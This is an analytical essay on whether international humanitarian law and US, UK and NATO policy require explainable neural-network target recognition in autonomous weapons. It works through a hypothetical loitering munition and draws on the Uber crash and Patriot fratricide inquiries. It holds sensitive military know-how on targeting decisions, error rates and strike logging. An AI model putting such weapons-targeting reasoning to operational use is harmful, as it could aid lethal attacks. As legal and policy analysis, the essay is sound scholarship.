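| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Technologies and data sources | Relevant personnel, who must be able to explain them | Binding inside the department; the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review only |
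| NATO principle, 2021 | AI applications | Not named | Political commitment, applied by each ally |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Systems and their outputs | Developers, operators, decision-makers and others | Binding inside the ministry; not statute |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | The state's own defence personnel | Not legally binding |

### What changed in 2026

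The American rules are under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and associated guidance.

The new policy calls for AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but does not mention explainability. Reliability and robustness concern performance. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, comes closest to explainability, but a system can be steerable without being explainable. For example, the munition's makers could lower its scores for harvesters by adding pictures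 of harvesters to the training set, without knowing what had raised those scores.

The updated directive must be consistent with these four aims. This does not require the department to delete the explainability line, but an official who wanted to do so could fairly point out that the President's list does not include explainability.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security article published on 24 July, still described the update as pending. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, three months after the deadline. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest available, and it contains the explainability line. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

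A week after the President signed, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. If the statute covered only human judgement, the department could still drop its explainability policy without asking Congress.

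An unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April points towards more autonomy. Bloomberg reviewed it and reported, in an article NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

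The department has written a more concrete rule on traceability. An instruction in force since 8 September requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers programmers' tools, not target recognisers. An auditor can ask to see these records, but it is hard to know what evidence would show that a technology is "explainable by relevant personnel".

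### How closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a report on how Pentagon AI projects compare with the department's six tenets of responsible AI. The department set out these tenets in a 2021 memo, building on the earlier ethical principles. GAO staff surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

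Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. In 2023, the office that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

The survey has only ten answers, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets cover much more than explainability. A directive also carries more weight than a memo. We therefore cannot use the survey to estimate how many American target recognisers meet the explainability requirement. But it is a reason not to assume that a sentence in a policy document changes what engineers build, especially when so few people have the job of following it up.

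### Why a state can require it at home and oppose it in a treaty

The United States told the UN group that humanitarian law contains no free-standing duty to understand a weapon. Directive 3000.09 doesn't claim otherwise. It is internal policy, and a government can ask more of its engineers than the law does without conceding a legal duty. If the same words were in a treaty, other states could accuse the United States of a breach and offer their own reading of "explainable".

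A directive is also much easier to change than a protocol. The President reopened Directive 3000.09 with one sentence, with a deadline of 90 days. A party that wanted to amend a protocol would have to persuade other governments, and in a body that works by consensus, a single rival could block the amendment.

Militaries probably also adopt these rules out of self-interest. An army that can explain its recognisers can repair them faster and is less likely to hit its own side, whatever other armies do. A treaty is worth more if rivals comply, but checking that they can explain their networks would require the kind of access that Turkey ruled out in September. A government that took the treaty seriously might give up its best networks while a less scrupulous one kept its own and claimed to comply.

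These are good reasons to be wary of a strict rule. They are weaker against a treaty clause that used the directive's wording and so let each state decide who its relevant personnel are and what they must be able to explain. The United States could sign such a clause now and change almost nothing. Britain's proposal in September was of this kind and closely resembled the principle in JSP 936. But such a clause would also require almost no change from every other state, including those whose weapons most worry the clause's supporters.

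## What legal reviewers, commanders and operators need to know before an attack

The American, British and NATO rules call for certain people to understand a weapon, but they don't specify how much each person needs to know. Humanitarian law is more helpful because it gives people different jobs. Before the loitering munition can attack a howitzer, a legal reviewer has to approve the weapon, a commander has to decide to use it in a particular place, and an operator has to launch it. Each needs certain facts to follow the law. They can learn some of those facts by watching the munition perform, but others may require an explanation of how its network works.

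Holland Michel treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities and asks what level of each is appropriate in a given use of a weapon. A munition is predictable if its crew can say what it will hit, and understandable if somebody can say why. When his study came out in 2020, UNIDIR's press release *Mystery Machines* said it was still not clear enough what part these qualities play in following existing law, or how to measure and enforce a threshold. Some of the disagreement about the law arises because people show that prediction is needed and then conclude that the law requires explanation.

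### The argument that fully opaque weapons are already unlawful

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, accept that humanitarian law does not regulate opaque AI directly. They start with why armies want it. Autonomy is most useful where people react too slowly or the enemy jams the radio link, and many of those places are complicated and change quickly. Programmers cannot write rules for everything a weapon might meet there, so developers turn to machine learning, which often produces a system whose workings nobody can follow.

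The rules on attacks refer to the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause and the advantage "anticipated" from it, so people must be able to foresee what a weapon will do in order to apply them. If a network is too opaque for its users to do this, they cannot carry out their duties, and using the weapon may be unlawful even though no rule forbids the network itself.

Kwik and Van Engers state this conclusion with varying confidence. In their introduction, they call AI with no degree of interpretability inconsistent with states' obligations. In their abstract, they write that its use "could" violate international law. At the end, they first say that one could argue this, but then say that sacrificing all interpretability for performance would clearly break humanitarian law.

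How many networks their conclusion covers also depends on what they mean by "fully opaque". They cite a distinction between strong black boxes, which are completely opaque, and weak ones, whose variables people can at least rank loosely by importance. The explanation method LIME produces a rough ranking of this kind for single images. The howitzer recogniser might therefore be a weak black box, in which case the conclusion would not cover it or most other image networks. If the ranking has to be correct to count, more networks would be fully opaque, because LIME has sometimes been unreliable.

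Kwik and Van Engers divide a state's duties into those during development, before deployment and after deployment. The duties during development mainly concern the reviewer, and those before deployment mainly concern the commander. After a wrong strike, Kwik and Van Engers want an explanation so that investigators can find the cause and decide who is to blame. Deciding who is to blame still depends partly on prediction, because they would more readily blame a user who knew, or should have known, that a certain enemy trick could cause the failure. But finding the cause requires some account of what went on inside the weapon.

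### The legal reviewer

The reviewer has to decide whether, and under what conditions, users can direct the munition at a lawful target and limit its effects. Some of this review has nothing to do with the network. Kwik and Van Engers imagine an AI-enabled machine that would be unlawful because it fires poison darts. That objection would not apply if the same AI fired ordinary bullets.

Judges have also found a weapon indiscriminate for reasons unrelated to opacity. Kwik and Van Engers mention the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Engineers can explain why unguided rockets scatter, but that does not make it lawful to fire them into a city.

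The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists what a weapon's performance depends on. The weapon's target profile, the general description that triggers a strike (such as a shape or heat signature), has to fit the legal definition of a military objective. The sensor has to detect the right information, the software and fuse have to work reliably, and the strike has to land where it should.

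Test engineers can measure most of this from outside, but the target profile is harder. Engineers wrote down the profile for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody did so for the munition. Its real profile is everything that would score 0.8 or more, while the training label "howitzer" only records what the designers wanted the profile to be. The reviewer can learn about the real profile by having engineers test the network on many kinds of object, or by finding out which features raise the score. Testing gives good answers about the objects tested, but a correct explanation would also give some idea of how the network treats objects nobody thought to test.

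Sometimes the reviewer can reject a target profile without an explanation of the network. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may drive trucks of the same shape, so the risk of hitting them is high. Explaining the network would not help, because the trucks differ in who is using them.

Kwik and Van Engers argue that opacity makes it difficult to guarantee a standard of safety, since conditions in the field can differ from the training data and nobody can test every situation. This is true, but the difficulty is in predicting what the network will do, and an explanation would reduce it but not remove it. They concede that the law does not require perfect accuracy, and they ask the international community to consider what numerical standard of reliability would be acceptable. A reviewer could apply such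 a standard without knowing how the network works. They also cite a much stricter view, that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote chance that it will behave unforeseeably. Few trained recognition systems would pass that test, even with a good explanation.

Kwik and Van Engers also argue that, during development, engineers can correct weaknesses and biases only if they can interpret them. This is too strong, because retraining can fix a fault that nobody has explained, but engineers have to notice the fault first. Kwik and Van Engers compare interpretability to asking students to explain their exam answers, which shows whether they have understood the subject. The comparison works well for faults that tests have missed, such as a recogniser's reliance on flattened ground. Engineers who could see that the ground was raising the score would know to test the recogniser with a howitzer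 on a paved road.

Natalie Salmanowitz, then a law student at Harvard, expected explanations to help in the same way. She wrote *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to assess the first phase of a programme on explainable AI. She thought that people testing a weapon in simulations could see which objects it recognised, which cues it prioritised and how it handled unfamiliar objects. She pointed out that this would not make the weapon better at distinguishing civilians from combatants, but it would show people the limits of that ability. They could then discuss whether the weapon was accurate enough, instead of whether anyone could predict its behaviour.

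In this account, the reviewer wants an explanation because it makes prediction easier, and would not need one if thorough testing gave equally good predictions. However, it is hard to know when testing is thorough enough. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby asks testers to list every possible cause of wrong behaviour and check the system for each one. Engineers could list many of these causes for a handwritten program by reading its code. For a neural network they would have to rely on experience and guesswork, and they would not test for any cause they failed to list.

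The ICRC goes further than Salmanowitz and says that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, so that the reviewer can anticipate how it will operate. In support, it quotes a 2021 draft by the chair of the UN expert group, which calls for a full understanding of the weapon's "capabilities and limitations" and sufficient confidence about its effects. That is a good argument for predictability, but the passage does not require anyone to know why the weapon behaves as it does.

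The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a modification changes its function or effects. Retraining the munition on pictures of harvesters could change all seven million weights, so the reviewer could not assume that its scores for trucks had stayed the same. Engineers could check by repeating the old tests. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper from the Asser Institute, argues for repeated assessment because many problems are discovered only after a failure has caused harm.

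### The commander

The commander has to know what the munition might strike in this area at this hour, how much civilian harm that would cause, and whether the harm would be excessive compared with the value of destroying a howitzer. If another feasible weapon or method would do less harm, the commander may have to choose it.

In the ICRC's view, each strike is an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. The commander therefore has to judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and flight time, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, but a crew that cannot intervene after launch has no later chance to make this judgement, whichever view is right.

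Suppose the reviewer has passed on error rates for each type of vehicle. The recogniser gives a score of 0.8 or more to 90% of howitzers, 0.5% of trucks and 10% of combine harvesters. The area contains two howitzers, 40 trucks and, during the day, 20 harvesters. On average, 1.8 howitzers, 0.2 trucks and 2 harvesters would reach that threshold. If the munition meets the vehicles in random order and dives at the first one that reaches it, it has a roughly even chance of hitting a truck or a harvester. At night, when the harvesters are in their sheds, the chance is about 7%.

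With these figures, a commander could see that a daytime attack would be hard to justify and that waiting until dark would greatly reduce the danger. None of the figures comes from inside the network, but they have to be broken down by vehicle type, because a single average for all other vehicles would hide the difference between day and night.

The ICRC would reject the daytime attack without weighing harm against advantage, because it considers an attack indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. It also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and which ones. A commander who knew only that 1% of other vehicles score 0.8 or more would presumably not meet this requirement, since the figure does not show which vehicles those are. Test results for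 each type of vehicle would provide that information.

The commander also needs to know who is near each possible target, and that information comes from surveillance and maps. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, argues that military institutions have a moral obligation, whenever possible, to improve a commander's ability to predict the good and harm an action will do. Explaining the network might help meet this obligation, but sending a scouting drone over the area first might improve the commander's predictions more.

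Kwik and Van Engers largely agree that the commander does not need an explanation. They say it would "probably not be reasonable or efficient" to push for interpretation at this stage, when lives are at stake and an expert would have to audit the algorithm on the spot. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation, including how other vehicles, people and enemy countermeasures might affect it. Interpretation should happen during development, and commanders should receive the results as short instructions.

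The Patriot air-defence system illustrates the danger of operators not knowing a weapon's weaknesses. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war that began in 2003. According to research on the system, one of the main causes was that too little effort had gone into finding its weaknesses during design, so its operators did not know about them. A warning could have helped the operators even if no engineer had been able to explain the weakness.

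Enemy deception is the best argument for giving the commander some explanation of how the network identifies targets. An enemy may wrap a howitzer's barrel in insulating cloth, or fix hot pipes to old buses as decoys, creating objects that no test included. Knowing that long, hot shapes raise the network's score would let a commander make a sensible guess about how it would classify both, which a list of error rates alone would not.

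The ICRC makes a similar point about precision-guided bombs. Users need to know whether a bomb relies on GPS or a laser to judge how false GPS signals or a smoke screen would affect it. One sentence can tell them this, and they need no knowledge of optics to understand it. A similar sentence could help the munition's crew, if engineers can summarise the recogniser's behaviour as briefly.

Article 36, a campaign organisation named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, asks for about the same level of knowledge. A speaker for the group said that commanders need to know how developers construct a weapon's target profile and what falls within it, including objects the weapon is not meant to hit, but that they do not need to be programmers.

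### The operator

The operator decides whether to launch the munition and, if the weapon allows it, whether to abort or override an attack. In the original example nobody watches after launch, so whether to launch is the only decision. The operator has to check that the area, hour and weather still match the commander's order, and that the munition carries the version of the network the reviewer approved and has no reported faults. An explanation of how the network works would add little to these checks.

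The duty to call off an attack that proves unlawful continues after launch, as far as feasible. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons should let users monitor the situation and deactivate the weapons in time. If another feasible weapon would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use it.

Suppose the army buys a version of the munition with a video link. The screen shows an infrared image, a rectangle around an object and a score of 0.91, and the operator has ten seconds to abort. Puscas regards the interface as central to control because it lets operators monitor a weapon and deactivate or override it. The operator needs to know whether the object is a howitzer and who is near it, and the image may show both. If it clearly shows a harvester, the operator should abort, regardless of why the network gave that score.

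The operator's task is harder with a radar image that people cannot easily read, because the network's score may then be the only information about what the object is. An attribution map might show that the score came mostly from a wall behind the vehicle, which would be a reason to abort. A picture from a second sensor would usually be more useful, because it would show the object itself. The map would help only if it matched what the network had computed and the operator could understand it within ten seconds. Researchers need to test experimentally whether people make better decisions with such a map.

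Salmanowitz expected that people supervising a weapon would detect early targeting mistakes more easily if they knew the system's output at each point and the reasons for it. She also suggested that a weapon might engage only if its explanation met certain criteria. For example, the munition's software could block a dive unless most of the score came from the barrel and hull. But nobody would read that explanation before the strike. The check would be an additional threshold, and engineers would have to test it like the existing one.

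Explanations can also make an operator too confident. Kwik and Van Engers note that explanations can serve to persuade, since users who doubt a system may second-guess it or refuse to use it. They therefore want explanations to be accurate as well as persuasive. An operator with ten seconds to decide would probably be worse off with a convincing but false explanation than with no explanation.

Boothby asks for a simpler test of whether the system reliably alerts the operator when it is not operating as designed. That would help with a broken sensor or corrupted software, but Boothby points out that a system can also make mistakes while working as designed. The munition might give a harvester a score of 0.91 with every component working, and the operator would see no fault warning.

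The law does not give a figure for how certain the operator must be. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes how abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a particular threshold. The munition's threshold of 0.8 is only an engineering setting, but it could easily be mistaken for the legally required level of certainty.

### Whether existing law requires an explanation

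The ICRC's 2025 paper contains the strongest claim that a weapon's legality depends on explainability. According to the paper, nobody can lawfully use a weapon that prevents its user from being able to "understand, predict or explain" its output, because doing so would be "tantamount to blind firing". The user could not direct the weapon at a specific military objective or control its effects, so it would be indiscriminate by nature.

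Blind firing is a good description of using a weapon that nobody can predict, but a poor one when the crew has reliable error rates for every type of vehicle in the area, even if they cannot explain the network. The ICRC's own account of what users must understand is also mostly about performance. Users need to know how the sensors work, what the target profile is, what effects the weapon may have in the circumstances, and how it could fail or react to enemy countermeasures. The target profile is the most likely of these to require examining the inside of the network, since nobody has written it down.

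The paper is less clear about learned recognisers in general. It lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable weapons, which would make the munition suspect from the start. Another passage singles out the risk that machine learning could change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun. That risk does not apply to the munition, because its weights stay fixed during flight.

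States are free to disagree with the ICRC's reading, and the United States did so in its statement to the UN group. The ICRC says that states hold different views about what follows from the existing rules, and gives this as a reason for a treaty. The organisation Article 36 wants a legal requirement of "explicability", partly to give national weapon reviews a basis for scrutiny. These proposals suggest that the duty is far from obvious in existing law, but they do not prove that it is missing, because a treaty can restate rules that already exist.

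Boothby raises the possibility that an autonomous weapon is unlawful if nobody can explain how its AI chooses targets, but does not adopt it. He observes that weapons with some of these functions already exist, and he expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage.

The most defensible reading of existing law is that attackers must foresee a weapon's effects well enough to apply the rules, and need an explanation of its neural network's outputs only if they can't foresee those effects any other way. A ship's defence against incoming missiles would rarely need one, because its targets and surroundings vary little. A system that identifies targets among all kinds of civilian traffic might well need one, because no test could include everything it would encounter.

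### Whether a statement of known limits is enough

Many officers would say that armies dealt with this problem long ago. A reviewer approves a weapon for certain conditions, the state writes those conditions into its instructions, and commanders follow them. Boothby describes this as the normal arrangement, under which commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons they receive are lawful within the limits set by the review and the documents on intended use. For the munition, the instructions might permit use over open desert, against vehicles 1 to 2.5 km away, and forbid it near working farm machinery. A commander could follow these instructions without knowing anything about neural networks.

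This view also fits what engineers mean by predictability. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* defines a weapon's predictability as behaving as anticipated within the task limits it was designed for, and describes it as a matter of degree. Every prediction about a weapon therefore has limits, and the instructions only have to state them correctly.

People can state only the limits they have found. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a targeting camera that might mistake trees for civilians. If tests have revealed this, soldiers can watch for it. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people in a way that testing never revealed, they will have no reason to suspect a mistake until after the shooting. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, expects failures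 of this kind in any autonomous system.

A cautious state could list the conditions in which a munition may be used and forbid its use in all others. Radiators would then matter only if the munition flew where the tests had not included any radiators. This is a much better rule than a list of known faults, and it may be good enough for many weapons.

The instructions for a weapon have to describe the conditions in which it may be used, including whatever affects the network's performance. A description that seems precise to a person, such as "open desert", can leave out something the network depends on. If the recogniser relies on the contrast between warm metal and cool sand, it may perform well in one desert and badly in another with darker, hotter ground. Engineers could discover this by testing in many deserts, or by learning that the contrast raises the recogniser's score. Without such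 tests or that explanation, the reviewer cannot know whether the instructions cover the conditions that matter.

A statement of known limits is therefore normally enough for commanders and operators, provided that somebody has checked it. The reviewer needs more than the statement because checking it is the reviewer's job. A state that buys the munition abroad is less able to do this than one that builds it, because the maker may not hand over the test data or the network. Its reviewer should insist on at least the test data and a chance to run further tests.

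For the munition, the following evidence would probably be sufficient:

| Role | Question | Sufficient evidence | Must it come from inside the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Can users direct it at howitzers and limit its effects? | Error rates for each type of object, from tests in the intended conditions | No, if the tests cover those conditions |
| Reviewer | In which conditions would its use be unlawful? | Tests in varied conditions, and evidence of what raises the score | Partly, unless the tests are very broad |
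| Reviewer | Has an update changed what it attacks? | The old tests repeated, with new ones for the change | No |
| Commander | What might it strike here and now? | Checked limits, error rates by type, and current intelligence on what is in the area | No, unless the area may hold untested objects or decoys |
| Commander | Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Those error rates, surveillance of the area, the blast radius and the value of the target | No |
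| Operator | Should I launch? | A match between the order, the conditions and the approved version, with no fault reported | No |
| Operator | Should I abort or override? | A readable image or a second sensor, and enough time to act | Only if the operator has no other way to check the target |

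## What investigators need after a wrong strike

Good test results can often replace an explanation of the network before an attack, but people want to know why a wrong strike happened. Suppose the munition dives at a combine harvester that scored 0.91 and kills the farmer driving it. An inquiry would have to establish what the sensor recorded, how the network classified it, what the people involved knew and decided, and whether they could have foreseen the mistake.

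Which of these answers matters most depends on who is to be held responsible for the death. A state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and under Additional Protocol I it may have to pay compensation if they break the rules. The farmer's government would have to show that the state launched the munition and that the attack was unlawful. A mistake alone does not make the attack unlawful, because the Protocol requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and feasible checks sometimes fail. The state's test results for harvesters would be important evidence, much more so than what any one officer thought.

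A war crime requires a guilty mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians means intentionally directing an attack at them. A crew that expected the munition to find howitzers did not intend to attack civilians. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal read the Protocol's word "wilfully" more broadly, to include recklessness. That reading might cover a commander who launched in daylight despite having seen error rates that implied a roughly even chance of hitting a truck or harvester.

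Command responsibility applies to commanders who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so the commander must have a human subordinate who did, such as an operator who keeps launching over working farms after earlier strikes have burned several harvesters. Investigators would need the reports of those strikes and proof of who received them.

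### What the logs of the Uber crash explained

A fatal car crash shows how much investigators can learn from logs. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the system classified her. The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

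| Seconds before impact | Label | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
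| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; recognised an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | None | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The logs and the system's design together show why the system predicted her path so badly. Engineers had programmed it to discard an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, so each time her label changed, it treated her as a new object with no history. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

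Other written rules explain why the car did not brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had the system suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency. When the system recognised this emergency, it could no longer avoid the collision without braking harder than its limits allowed. That was still true when the second ended, and its design did not allow it to brake hard just to soften the impact.

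Investigators cannot tell from the logs why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again. The NTSB says in its report that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. This explains the wrong path prediction better than the wrong label, since the NTSB also says that the system could identify pedestrians and only failed to expect them to cross there. The NTSB adds that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, which is true but would apply equally to any other wrong label.

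Uber nevertheless seems to have fixed the fault. It changed the software to keep an object's history and to allow for people crossing anywhere, then replayed the crash in a simulation. The September 2018 version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, but it shows that good records let engineers test a new system on an old accident.

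Investigators also had records of the operator's conduct. She told them she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but its log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. A camera had filmed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

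Investigators could decide whether Uber could have foreseen the danger without looking inside the network. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had met people crossing mid-block, and it used motorised dummies to train them for that. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed an "anticipated safety risk". The agency does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of damages suits, but a court would want the same kind of evidence.

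The investigators depended heavily on Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that the company supplied the data summary and the playback, and that the chief of staff of its self-driving division belonged to the group that examined them. Investigators could check the car's movements against data from Volvo's control modules, but they could not check the labels, which those modules did not contain. An army investigating its own munition would have at least as much control over the evidence, usually with no outside agency asking for it.

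### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, the Patriot air-defence system classified aircraft and missiles using rules written by people, yet it shot down two friendly jets. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile and fired, killing both crew members.

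The board of inquiry could identify the rule that had failed. Programmers had based the criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Investigators of the harvester strike could not identify a failed rule, because nobody had written down criteria for a howitzer that they could compare with the harvester.

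The criteria were only part of the cause. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have answered the battery's radio query automatically, had a fault unknown to the jet's crew. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

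Knowing the cause did not settle who was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that officials at US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder in the British aircraft. They found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

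The public account of the second shootdown, which killed a US Navy pilot on 2 April, is much less complete. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook his F/A-18 for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The official summary does not explain how they confused a plane's radar profile with that of a faster missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, says that across the Patriot incidents there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

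Readable rules make a cause easier to find if investigators also have data to compare with them. They had such data for the Tornado, whose flight recorder survived, but the British Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* lists difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format among the reasons for delay. The two countries were close allies, and the board praised the US Army's help. A farmer's government could expect far less help from an enemy.

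The best evidence that the Patriot errors were foreseeable came from old test reports. In a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes that a series of operational tests had shown the system could misclassify what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not cover it. Instead, the Patriot community encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley traces the operators' failings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier.

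Simple arithmetic also pointed to the danger. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during a campaign in which Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With 60 Patriot units deployed, they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. An inquiry into the munition should request the same kind of estimate and ask whether anyone made one before the launch.

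### What the munition would have to transmit

Investigators could examine the Uber car and the Patriot battery because both survived. The munition destroys its sensor, its computer and usually its target, so it has to transmit the evidence before impact or store it in a protected recorder.

Investigators would need the image that went into the network, the rectangles and scores that came out, and the threshold in use. They would also need the time, position and height, any sensor faults, and any commands from the operator. The maker could keep a copy of the weights on the ground, as long as the munition reported exactly which version it carried.

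None of this is a lot of data. An infrared frame of 640 by 640 pixels, at one byte per pixel, is about 0.4 megabytes and could be sent over a slow link of one megabit per second in a little over three seconds. Any compression should be lossless, since even small changes to the image might change the score when investigators run it through the network again.

The munition should also send the history of its scores, because a single frame would not show how they changed. If the NTSB had received only the last label, it would have known that the car classified the woman as a bicycle, but not that the label had kept changing. Ten seconds of scores and positions for one object, at 30 frames per second, would take up about 10 kilobytes, which the same link could send in less than a tenth of a second. If a harvester's score wavered between 0.4 and 0.91 before the dive, that would suggest that the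 army should have required a steady score.

Armies will object that transmissions can reveal a weapon's location, and that they want autonomy partly because enemies jam radio links. A protected recorder avoids both problems, but it adds weight and may land where only the enemy can collect it. An army could program the munition not to dive until a ground station had acknowledged the data, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link. It would be more practical to send the score history from the first detection onwards, send images when the link allows, and store the rest on board.

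Investigators need the image, because no method can explain the strike without it. If they also have the exact weights, they could reproduce the score, then erase the harvester's unloading pipe from the picture and see whether the score falls, which is a crude version of what attribution methods do. They could also apply any better methods invented years later.

In September 2026, Utrecht University and its partner proposed that states should retain records such as operational logs. The proposal is worth adopting even for people who doubt that anyone can explain a neural network. But its wording is weak because it covers only how the weapon functioned, not what people knew. A state could keep perfect logs of the dive and still lose the test report that warned about harvesters.

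A better sentence would also require states to keep the model version, the test results, the warnings given to commanders and the orders those commanders issued. It would specify how long states must keep these records and who may see them. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Peru was willing to drop the word "internal" from the draft's paragraph on investigations, and Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate is not purely a domestic matter, but neither asked for foreign access to the logs.

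### Whether opacity lets everyone disown the result

Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that an opaque weapon makes it harder to hold people accountable for its outcomes. This might happen after the harvester strike. The operator followed the commander's order, the commander relied on the reviewer's approval, and the reviewer relied on the maker's tests. The maker's engineers never wrote a rule about harvesters and cannot say why the network gave one a score of 0.91. All of them may be telling the truth, yet the farmer's family has nobody to hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

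The usual reply is that people are responsible for the decision to field and use the weapon, whatever happens inside it. Peru told the UN group that accountability cannot pass to machines. On this view, a commander who launches a munition without knowing what it might hit cannot plead ignorance, because launching it without knowing was itself wrong. IHLYI, an observer organisation, wanted states to consider the people who design, program and test these weapons as well, if their conduct meets the legal standards for responsibility.

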